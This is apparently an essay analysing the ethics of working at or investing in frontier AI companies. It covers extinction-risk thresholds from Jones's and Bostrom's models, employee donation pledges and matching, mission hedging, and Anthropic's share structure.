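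With log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of a year reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total chance of extinction is about one in three. Jones compares this growth in consumption to the gap between living standards in the United States and in the poorest countries. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

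If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the threshold falls to 5, below today's 6, and society shouldn't run the AI at all under any of the three assumptions. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody could currently tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, yet with log utility, going from 1% to 2% cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

The second model replaces the annual danger with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and AI can also lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays at 1% or halves. Each figure below is the largest one-time chance of extinction that the benefits would justify.

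| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from fast growth to infinite consumption barely changes the largest risk worth taking, but doubling the length of life raises it a lot, because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones discounts future years by 1% for time and another 1% for the chance of having died, so a constant stream of good years is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, good years now. If the death rate halves to 0.5%, the stream is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Risking 50 to get 67 is worthwhile up to a 25% chance of losing everything, which accounts for most of the 27% and 29% in the table.

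The results differ more when the future gets more weight. In one version with infinite consumption and γ at 3, the justified risk falls to 0.9% if lives stay the same length and rises to 91% if they double. The 91% comes from a drop in the discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. It also assumes that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives mean faster population growth forever. In a simpler example, where the number of births each year is fixed, Jones gets 50%. It would be unwise to use the 91% as a guide to how much danger to accept.

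Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that agreeing with them would lower the limits.

Equity goes to the employee who earns it, but a treatment for ageing could also reach people who never worked at an AI company. The hope of a much longer life is therefore a selfish reason to want somebody to build AI safely, but it is a reason to take a particular job only to the extent that the job makes the treatment arrive sooner or makes it more likely to arrive at all.

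### When a selfish person would stop waiting

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of delay, though he says it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. A simple model of timing shows how a selfish person and humanity would differ over how long to wait. Suppose that deploying a superintelligent system either ends every other threat or kills everyone, and that its danger falls by a fraction r each year as research improves. Waiting also has a cost, because each year brings a probability b of dying from something else. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the danger has fallen to about:

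b/(b + r)

If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and the risk from deploying an AI system falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait to deploy it until that risk is about 1%. Someone who cares only about their own survival also has to count heart disease, cancer and accidents. If these bring their yearly chance of death to 1%, they would deploy the system once the risk fell to about 9%.

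The risk of catastrophe that a self-interested person should accept depends heavily on age. A healthy 30-year-old whose total chance of dying is 0.3% a year should wait until that risk falls to about 3%, so self-interest ought to make young engineers more patient than elderly investors. A government that fears losing a war might be as impatient as an old person, since its own survival is less secure than humanity's.

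The gap between these thresholds can make safety research backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the danger from 12% to 6%. A selfish developer with a 9% threshold would now deploy at once instead of waiting, though humanity would still prefer to wait until the danger fell to 1%. The technique has helped if the developer would otherwise have deployed about three years later at 9%, but it may have made things worse if governments would have used those years to impose a stricter standard.

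### Owning part of a much richer future

Some people want AI shares because they could be worth far more after AI has transformed the economy than they are today. Sam Altman said in 2019 that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. He added that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to own that much. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), a letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, quotes the remark.

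When OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, it capped returns for both investors and employees and promised everything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $1 million investment could return no more than $100 million.

A cap like this removes much of the reward for gambling. For example, a careful plan might be certain to return 100 times an investor's money, while a reckless plan has an 80% chance of returning 1,000 times and a 20% chance of destroying everything. For someone who invested $1 million, the reckless plan has an expected return of $800 million without the cap but only $80 million with it, which is less than the careful plan's $100 million. Altman gave a similar reason for the cap in 2021, saying that with such powerful systems "you do not want an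 incentive to maximize profit indefinitely."

OpenAI's profit cap loosened and then disappeared. OpenAI negotiated the limit separately with each later investor, and in 2021 Altman said it had fallen to single digits. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to remove the cap. A forum thread, *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, quotes the company's explanation that a cap had made sense when a single project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AI companies.

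The new structure took effect that October. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all holders now own ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company, with no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so a charity would still receive some of the gains from an extreme success, and the other shareholders, including staff, would receive the rest.

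Owning shares might matter more once AI can do all work. Wages have historically made up most of national income, and owners of capital (machines, buildings and other productive property) have received 20% to 40%. One reason is that machines need workers, as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that robots and AI would remove this limit, and that the owners' share would approach 100%. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the change, or to those among them who saved and invested the most.

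Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a popular belief that people would keep roughly the economic rank they held when advanced AI arrived, because nobody could get rich by working any more and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice. On this view, the money an AI engineer earns before then would secure a permanent place near the top.

The possibility that wages vanish is a strong reason to own something, but a weaker reason to own a great deal. Suppose the economy grows 55-fold, as in Jones's log example, and investments keep pace. Then $100,000 now in a broad stock fund would become $5.5 million in today's money, and $5 million would become $275 million. Spending 4% a year would give the first owner $220,000 to live on and the second $11 million. With γ at 2, the larger fortune makes a year of life only about 2.6% more valuable.

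The fund might do worse than this if a few AI companies took most of the gains. A person's rank in wealth could also matter for its own sake, or for buying things that growth can't multiply. Trammell suggests, for example, that the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Alexander is unimpressed by the worry about rank. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from January 2026, he jokes that even if a few oligarchs end up with everything, Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst outcome is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He adds that if these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, so it would be a waste to spend them pursuing a slightly bigger moon.

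Any of these fortunes would also depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce the legal claims that shares represent. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi lists assumptions that Trammell's argument needs, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they still control their own decisions when AI can outthink them, and that everyone respects property claims of unlimited size forever. An employee could survive a loss of human control and still own nothing. Even if humans kept control, voters without jobs would have good reason to tax a small group that owned most of the world. OpenAI's cap is a small precedent for such changes, since a binding promise about who would receive the surplus lasted six years.

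Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity keeps control, the economy grows enormously, and governments leave the largest fortunes alone. The extra 2.6% is then worth about 0.8% of the value of the engineer's life. That would be a poor reason to support a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, including the engineer. But it is nearly 80,000 times the one in ten million that the job adds to the engineer's own risk of death, so someone who considers only their own interests has reason to take the job even if the distant benefit is doubtful.

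## Using the money for good: donations and investments

An engineer who plans to give the $5 million away has a stronger argument than one who keeps it, because the money then helps strangers, who are also the people the job endangers. Taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay is called earning to give. MacAskill (2013) defended it for corporate lawyers against the objection that their work benefits big business and makes the poor worse off. The idea was familiar at Anthropic from the start. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good.

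### What staff and founders have promised

According to one Anthropic employee in an online discussion, the company donates three shares for every share that relatively early employees pledge to charity, on up to half of their equity. For later employees, it donates one share for every share pledged, on up to a quarter of their equity. This employee had made a legally binding pledge of half their equity and expected to donate most of the rest.

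Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation match, and cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock. At $95 a share, Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion, or 2.3 times what the employees pledged, so most of the pledged stock must belong to people on the more generous matching terms. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg describes this cost in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* as a surprise in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

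The founders' 80% pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders can also give without losing control of the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that each founder can part with 98% of their shares and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share. Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, so it was not mainly an attempt to make up for the risk of catastrophe.

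Little of this money seems to have reached working charities by late November 2026. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027. Shares can also sit for years in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor the tax benefit at once and lets them pick the charities later. The clearest payment so far came from the company itself, which promised $50 million to San Francisco-area nonprofits and has sent the first $500,000 to a food bank and three other local groups. The employee who described the match said colleagues had already done some very substantial things that were still confidential.

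Past technology fortunes give some reason to doubt that the money will be donated. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency. A donor may also need the company's permission to give away equity. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that OpenAI used the prospect of such donations to attract recruits, then allowed them about 18 months late.

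### How much risk a gift can offset

Suppose the engineer donates the whole $5 million. At $5,000 per life saved, the gift would save 1,000 lives, and an added catastrophe risk of about 1.2 in ten million would cancel that benefit. The current cost is slightly higher, averaging $5,500 per life for the money that the charity evaluator GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets in 2022–2024, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. At that cost, the gift would save 909 lives, and the break-even risk would fall to about 1.1 in ten million.

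A job that adds one in ten million to the risk causes 820 expected deaths. The gift would save 909 lives, for a net gain of 89. If the engineer kept a fifth of the money, the rest would save 727 lives, which is fewer than the expected deaths, so the job would do net harm.

The match can change this a great deal. The table below assumes $5 million in shares and ignores tax.

| What the engineer gives | Amount reaching charity | Lives saved | Break-even risk |
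|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tenth, unmatched | $0.5 million | 91 | 1 in 90 million |
| A quarter, matched 1:1 | $2.5 million | 455 | 1 in 18 million |
| Everything, unmatched | $5 million | 909 | 1 in 9 million |
| Everything, with a quarter matched 1:1 | $6.25 million | 1,136 | 1 in 7.2 million |
| Half, matched 3:1 | $10 million | 1,818 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Everything, with half matched 3:1 | $12.5 million | 2,273 | 1 in 3.6 million |

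An early employee who donates half with a match and keeps $2.5 million offsets twice as much risk as someone who donates everything without a match. A new recruit gets much less help from matching.

The table counts the whole gift, but charities might have received some of that money anyway. Suppose the engineer would have given $500,000 from another job, and the next candidate would have pledged a tenth of the same stake with a 1:1 match, sending another $1 million to charity. An unmatched gift of $5 million then adds only $3.5 million, or 636 lives saved. Anyone who subtracts the replacement's gifts should also subtract the harm the replacement would have done. In the case most favourable to the engineer, that leaves 82 added deaths, far fewer than the 636 lives saved.

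The offset is less convincing for Anthropic as a whole. At $5,500 per life, the founders' $112 billion would save about 20 million people, which an added risk of a quarter of a percentage point would cancel. Canelakes' figures put the employees' pledges, the match and the company's own charitable fund at about $136 billion at the offer price. Including these raises the break-even risk to just over half a percentage point. This is still generous, because nobody could spend $248 billion on mosquito nets and keep saving lives at $5,500 each. If Anthropic adds a full percentage point to the risk by making everyone hurry, its donors can't compensate by saving lives from malaria and would have to reduce the risk itself.

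### Gifts that reduce the risk from AI

At GiveWell's cost per life saved, saving as many lives as a one-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk would cost $451 billion, so a donor should prefer AI safety if it can achieve that cut for less. If $10 billion would be enough and every dollar contributed equally, a $5 million gift would lower the risk by five in a million and save 41,000 lives in expectation. That would offset the expected harm from a job 50 times as dangerous as the one above.

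Nobody knows how much it costs to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point, but estimates of the value of a safety career give an idea of the range. Hazem's estimate is much lower than those in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*. If donors pay $250,000 a year for 30 years, a career costs $7.5 million, and a $5 million gift pays for two-thirds of one. On Hazem's original figures, and counting only people alive today, that gift would save about 210 lives, less than a quarter as many as if it were spent on mosquito nets. On the *Microdooms* figures, it would save between 55,000 and 1.6 million.

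An engineer can't fairly assume that the gift has a large effect on the risk and the job a small one. If spending $5 million on outside researchers can change the risk by five in a million, a well-placed engineer at a leading company can probably change it by a similar amount, perhaps in the wrong direction. A few years of one engineer's work costs Anthropic about as much as the gift. The engineer would need a reason to think that a dollar spent on safety affects the risk much more than a dollar spent on capabilities. The fact that far fewer people work on safety may be such a reason, but the argument has to include it.

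Money for safety may also soon be less scarce. If many Anthropic employees start giving in the same few months, the most promising projects will find funders quickly, and another $5 million will achieve less than it would today. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, warned in Pollard's article that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some of the most useful spending might be political rather than charitable. The employee who had pledged half their equity later wondered whether this was a mistake, because political donations might do more good even after allowing for the match and the tax advantages of charitable giving. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

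### Money that arrives too late

A critic in the same online discussion argued that time was running out and that being a rich philanthropist was pointless if the world ended before you spent the money. The strength of this objection depends on what the money is for.

A malaria donor loses little by waiting. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% over the next decade and spread evenly, waiting a year reduces the gift's expected value by about 1%. But safety research has to be done before companies build the systems it is meant to make safe. If there is a 30% chance that they build them before an employee can sell any shares, the employee's gift to safety research loses at least 30% of its expected value. The loss is probably larger, because research funded sooner gives later researchers more to build on.

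Waiting can also produce a larger gift. According to the employee, many colleagues with an early chance to sell shares used the proceeds to exercise more of their stock options, since they expected to have far more to give later. Someone who expects $1 million to become $3 million in two years would do more good by waiting if a dollar will then do more than a third as much good as it does now. Waiting was a good bet for people who held Anthropic stock while its value multiplied. It looks worse for a donor who thinks the important decisions about AI will come within those two years.

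The objection is stronger for people who have not joined yet. An engineer who starts in 2027 on a four-year vesting schedule won't own half the grant until 2029. If AI can do most of that engineer's job by 2030, as many Anthropic staff expect, a plan to earn first and give later has little room for delay.

### Taking a harmful job to do more good

Many people would hesitate to take a harmful job even if their donations would save more lives than the job would end. Todd and MacAskill conclude in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that people should not take a career for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm. They think avoiding such careers is usually right even for someone who judges actions only by their consequences.

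Estimates of the benefits of taking a harmful job in order to donate tend to be too high, especially when the person making them stands to gain money, influence or status. Such a job can also do harm that is easy to miss. It can weaken the holder's character, make the work more acceptable to others who won't donate anything, and damage the reputation of the causes the holder supports. Effective altruism's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main funders, went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud.

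Todd and MacAskill also want people to allow for the possibility that consequences aren't all that matters. In a survey of 931 philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards the view that they are. There is also often a less harmful job that is nearly as good in other ways. Someone who wants to earn to give in finance, for example, can choose venture capital over a business that markets its products deceptively.

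They do allow exceptions, such as Schindler's factories. They have the impression that many philosophers would accept a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large. People who care mainly about consequences might accept a ratio of 10, and people with stricter views might require more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, a ratio of between two and five may be enough. When the ratio is below 100, they ask whether the person would be harming people as a means to an end, whether the harm would be without those people's consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any of these is true, it is probably best to refuse the job.

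The engineer's unmatched $5 million saves 909 lives, while the job causes 820 expected deaths, a ratio of only 1.1. For the ratio to reach 5, the job could add at most one in 45 million to the risk, and for it to reach 100, at most about one in 900 million. The danger is a side effect, since the engineer would earn as much if the company's models were perfectly safe, and this favours the lower threshold. But the people at risk have not agreed to it. Todd and MacAskill's procedure therefore counts against the job unless the engineer is confident that the ratio is above 100. They add that these ratios assume the harms and benefits are certain, and that people should be more cautious when they are not.

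A safety researcher whose work actually lowers the risk has no harm to offset, so any donation is an extra benefit. Carlsmith decided to accept equity at Anthropic for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but he also mentioned security, freedom to change careers and helping his family.

### Investors who fear AI

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind and Anthropic because he considered AI a threat. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* quotes his reason: "I want to displace money that doesn't care". He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, although he worried that helping create another competitor was also "proliferation". He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted.

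By 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems.

Taking a careless investor's place does good only if the careful investor uses the shares differently, for example by pressing for safety or giving away the profits. The effect also depends on where the displaced investor's money goes. Suppose a careful investor puts $10 million into an AI company, and a venture fund that would have supplied the same amount puts $4 million of it into a rival instead. The first company has no more money than it would have had anyway, but the industry has $4 million more.

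Tallinn later defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He wrote that prominent AI founders can easily raise money without him, and that the richer he is, the more he gives. He was certain that Anthropic could have raised as much from others, perhaps at a better price, though he thought the names of safety-minded investors might have helped it recruit its first staff. If they did, his investment may have helped the company more through his reputation than his money. He acknowledged that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

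Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. When asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times, he said he didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify people or projects he can be confident won't do more harm than good. This is a problem for any plan to profit from AI and donate the gains, because the donor has to find a good use for the money.

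Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was another early Anthropic investor. According to Pollard, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. The couple also founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $8 billion to causes including global health and AI safety. Any gains from the stake can now go to good causes, and the transfer is harder to reverse than the Anthropic founders' pledges. Anthropic had already received the money, however, so the transfer doesn't change the effects of the original investment.

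### New shares and existing shares

Investors fund a company when they buy new shares from it, but when they buy existing shares from another investor, the money goes to the seller. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees and expenses, from its public offering and the private sale alongside it. The trading that followed did not change that amount.

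Suppose this $117 billion raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. Someone who bought $10,000 of the new shares would then be responsible for about seven expected deaths. Offsetting those deaths by donating mosquito nets would cost about $38,500, nearly four times the investment. But if other buyers would have supplied 99% of the investor's $10,000 anyway, the investor would need to donate only $385. Demand for the shares was strong enough for Anthropic to set a price above the range it had advertised, so a small buyer probably displaced someone else.

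Even a very large share purchase can partly replace other funding. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could request $20 billion in further financing from Google, but Google's purchase of about $10 billion in stock reduced that to $10 billion. Anthropic also had plenty of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. But it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so it will probably need investors again.

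Buying existing shares can help a company indirectly by raising its share price. A higher price lets the company raise more money from each new share and give its staff fewer shares for the same pay. If Anthropic later sold $10 billion of new stock, a price 1% higher would bring in an extra $100 million for the same number of shares. But a small investor can't move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars by anything like 1%, and other investors would tend to sell if the price rose for no good reason.

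### Mission hedging

Another reason Tallinn gave for investing in AI was that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly. Mission hedging means holding investments that pay most when the problem one wants to solve is at its worst. Such investments can do more good than others with the same expected return.

Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If the donor buys AI shares, they will be worth $2.5 million if AI advances quickly and $0.5 million if it advances slowly. A fund of unrelated companies will be worth $1.5 million either way. Each dollar donated saves three times as many lives if AI advances quickly, because the danger is greater.

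| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of the AI shares | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Value of the other fund | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Lives saved by each $1 million given | 300 | 100 | |
| Lives saved by giving away the AI shares | 750 | 50 | 400 |
| Lives saved by giving away the other fund | 450 | 150 | 300 |

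The AI shares save a third more lives on average because they provide the most money when each dollar does the most good. The other fund does better if each $1 million saves 100 lives when AI advances quickly and 300 when it advances slowly. The AI shares would then save 200 lives on average, and the other fund would still save 300.

That reversal could easily happen. If AI advances very quickly, donations may come too late to matter. When AI shares do well, safety groups will also tend to have many other rich donors, so one more will matter less. Canelakes calculates that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, lost about $12 billion in value when the share price fell from $95 to $87.64. Shares could also collapse when the danger is greatest, for instance if an accident leads governments to stop the most advanced projects.

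Mission hedging is therefore most useful to donors who support work that AI employees neglect and who could spend the money quickly. They can hedge without giving an AI company new money by buying existing shares from other investors, or shares in companies that sell chips and electricity to the whole industry. An Anthropic employee has much less reason to hedge this way, because most of their wealth already depends on AI.

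### Votes and divestment

Some investors hope to make a company safer by voting their shares. Public investors in Anthropic have almost no chance to do this. Their Class A stock has one vote per share but can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no economic stake through the share they vote, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

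If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold stock that normally has no votes, so even Anthropic's biggest business partners can't easily outvote the founders.

This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want them to put profit ahead of safety, but also from those who want the opposite. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. A safety-minded investor who buys Anthropic shares therefore mostly relies on the founders' judgement. Tallinn, by contrast, dealt directly with the founders and could argue over who should join the board.

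Investors who disapprove of Anthropic can sell their shares, but this takes no money from the company because someone else buys them. Divestment by one small holder therefore does about as little good as the purchase did harm. A large campaign could lower the price for a while and make the next round of fundraising more expensive, but investors who care only about returns would have a reason to buy the cheaper shares. Divestment may have more effect as a public statement. If a well-known safety donor sold their stake and explained why, some engineers might turn down jobs at the company, and those engineers would be harder to replace than the donor's money.

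## What the value of the future adds

In the calculations so far, N, the number of lives at stake, is the 8.2 billion people alive today, and each counts as an ordinary human life. Many people who defend building AI have a larger benefit in mind. Some are thinking of a civilisation that could last for millions of years, and others of much longer lives for people already alive. These two hopes lead to very different conclusions about how fast to build AI.

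On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live, so a long-lived civilisation matters most. Longer lives for people alive now matter most on a person-affecting view, where outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, has worked through both views in papers written 23 years apart.

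### Why a vast future argues against haste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how much humanity loses by waiting to settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, it could hold 10^23 people, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

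Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose a civilisation among the stars would last a billion years, a modest figure given that galaxies last for billions. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of that future in expectation, or 10 million years, so it is worth a delay of up to that length. The number of people per star doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both losses equally.

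Conversely, bringing that future forward by a year gains a billionth of it. On the total view, doing so is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than one in a billion. A job that raises the risk by one in ten million does as much harm as a 100-year delay. An engineer who expects an enormous future therefore has a very strong reason to care whether δ is positive or negative, but almost no reason to care about speed for its own sake.

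Humanity shouldn't necessarily wait 10 million years, because delay is also dangerous if superintelligence would protect people from other threats. In the earlier example about timing, those threats had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. A year's delay would then reduce the expected value of the future by about a thousandth, a million times as much as the lost time alone would.

The argument also works only if distant years count nearly as much as near ones. Bostrom says it still holds with some discounting of the future, but not much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth only 100 years at today's value, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year.

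### The surgery argument

Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting view would give speed more weight, because people alive today benefit from new technology only if they live to see it. He developed this point in a series of models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

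His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

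(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high mainly because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life is now.

Most people also care more about the next few decades than about the year 3000. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, and the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%. Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many, as extra dollars are to the rich. Bostrom represents this with a γ of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life, which lowers the threshold to 61%. In Jones's model, doubling people's lifespans justified much less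 risk, partly because Jones assumed that the value of extra money falls far more steeply as people get richer.

### How long to wait

A patient can also put off surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

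Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. This formula is almost the same as the earlier rule for a selfish person, b/(b + r). In the model, it is best to launch once the risk falls to about 19% if research cuts it by a tenth each year, or about 3% if research halves it each year.

The table shows how long *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

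| Assumption added | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety progress | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

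Discounting lengthens the best wait and a better life after launch shortens it, but in all four versions the best time to launch comes while the risk is still substantial. When waiting is best, the remaining risk at launch is about 15% to 25%. The wait is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only a little.

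The death rate in these models is too high for short waits. A constant 2.5% a year implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but at 170,000 a day the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. The constant rate gives the right average life expectancy but places too many deaths early on, since most people die in old age. With 0.76% in the formula, the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. Someone who counts only people alive today, accepts Hubinger's 10%, and expects research to cut the risk by a tenth each year should therefore prefer to wait.

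### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

Under these assumptions, the best time to pause is just after developers reach that point and before they deploy the system widely. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many starting risks, the best pause lasts months or a few years. In some versions, it is also worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

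When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would also justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years.

He worries that a pause could in practice come too early, drive research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who currently leads and that any lead is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

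### What the models leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had written a paper that counts only people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found the movement to protect future generations. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being and ignore most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He adds that the paper never mentions consent.

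Bostrom allows for concern about other living people. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. No opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to survive.

Even a modest concern for later generations can change the result considerably. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by 5% a year. In the basic model, people maximise their life expectancy, at 774 years, by waiting about nine years and launching at a risk of 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those 774 years for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years and halve the risk to about 16%, while still expecting to live for almost 700 years.

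Another objection is that the simplest model gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the rest. Anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is even worse, because the mass killing would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

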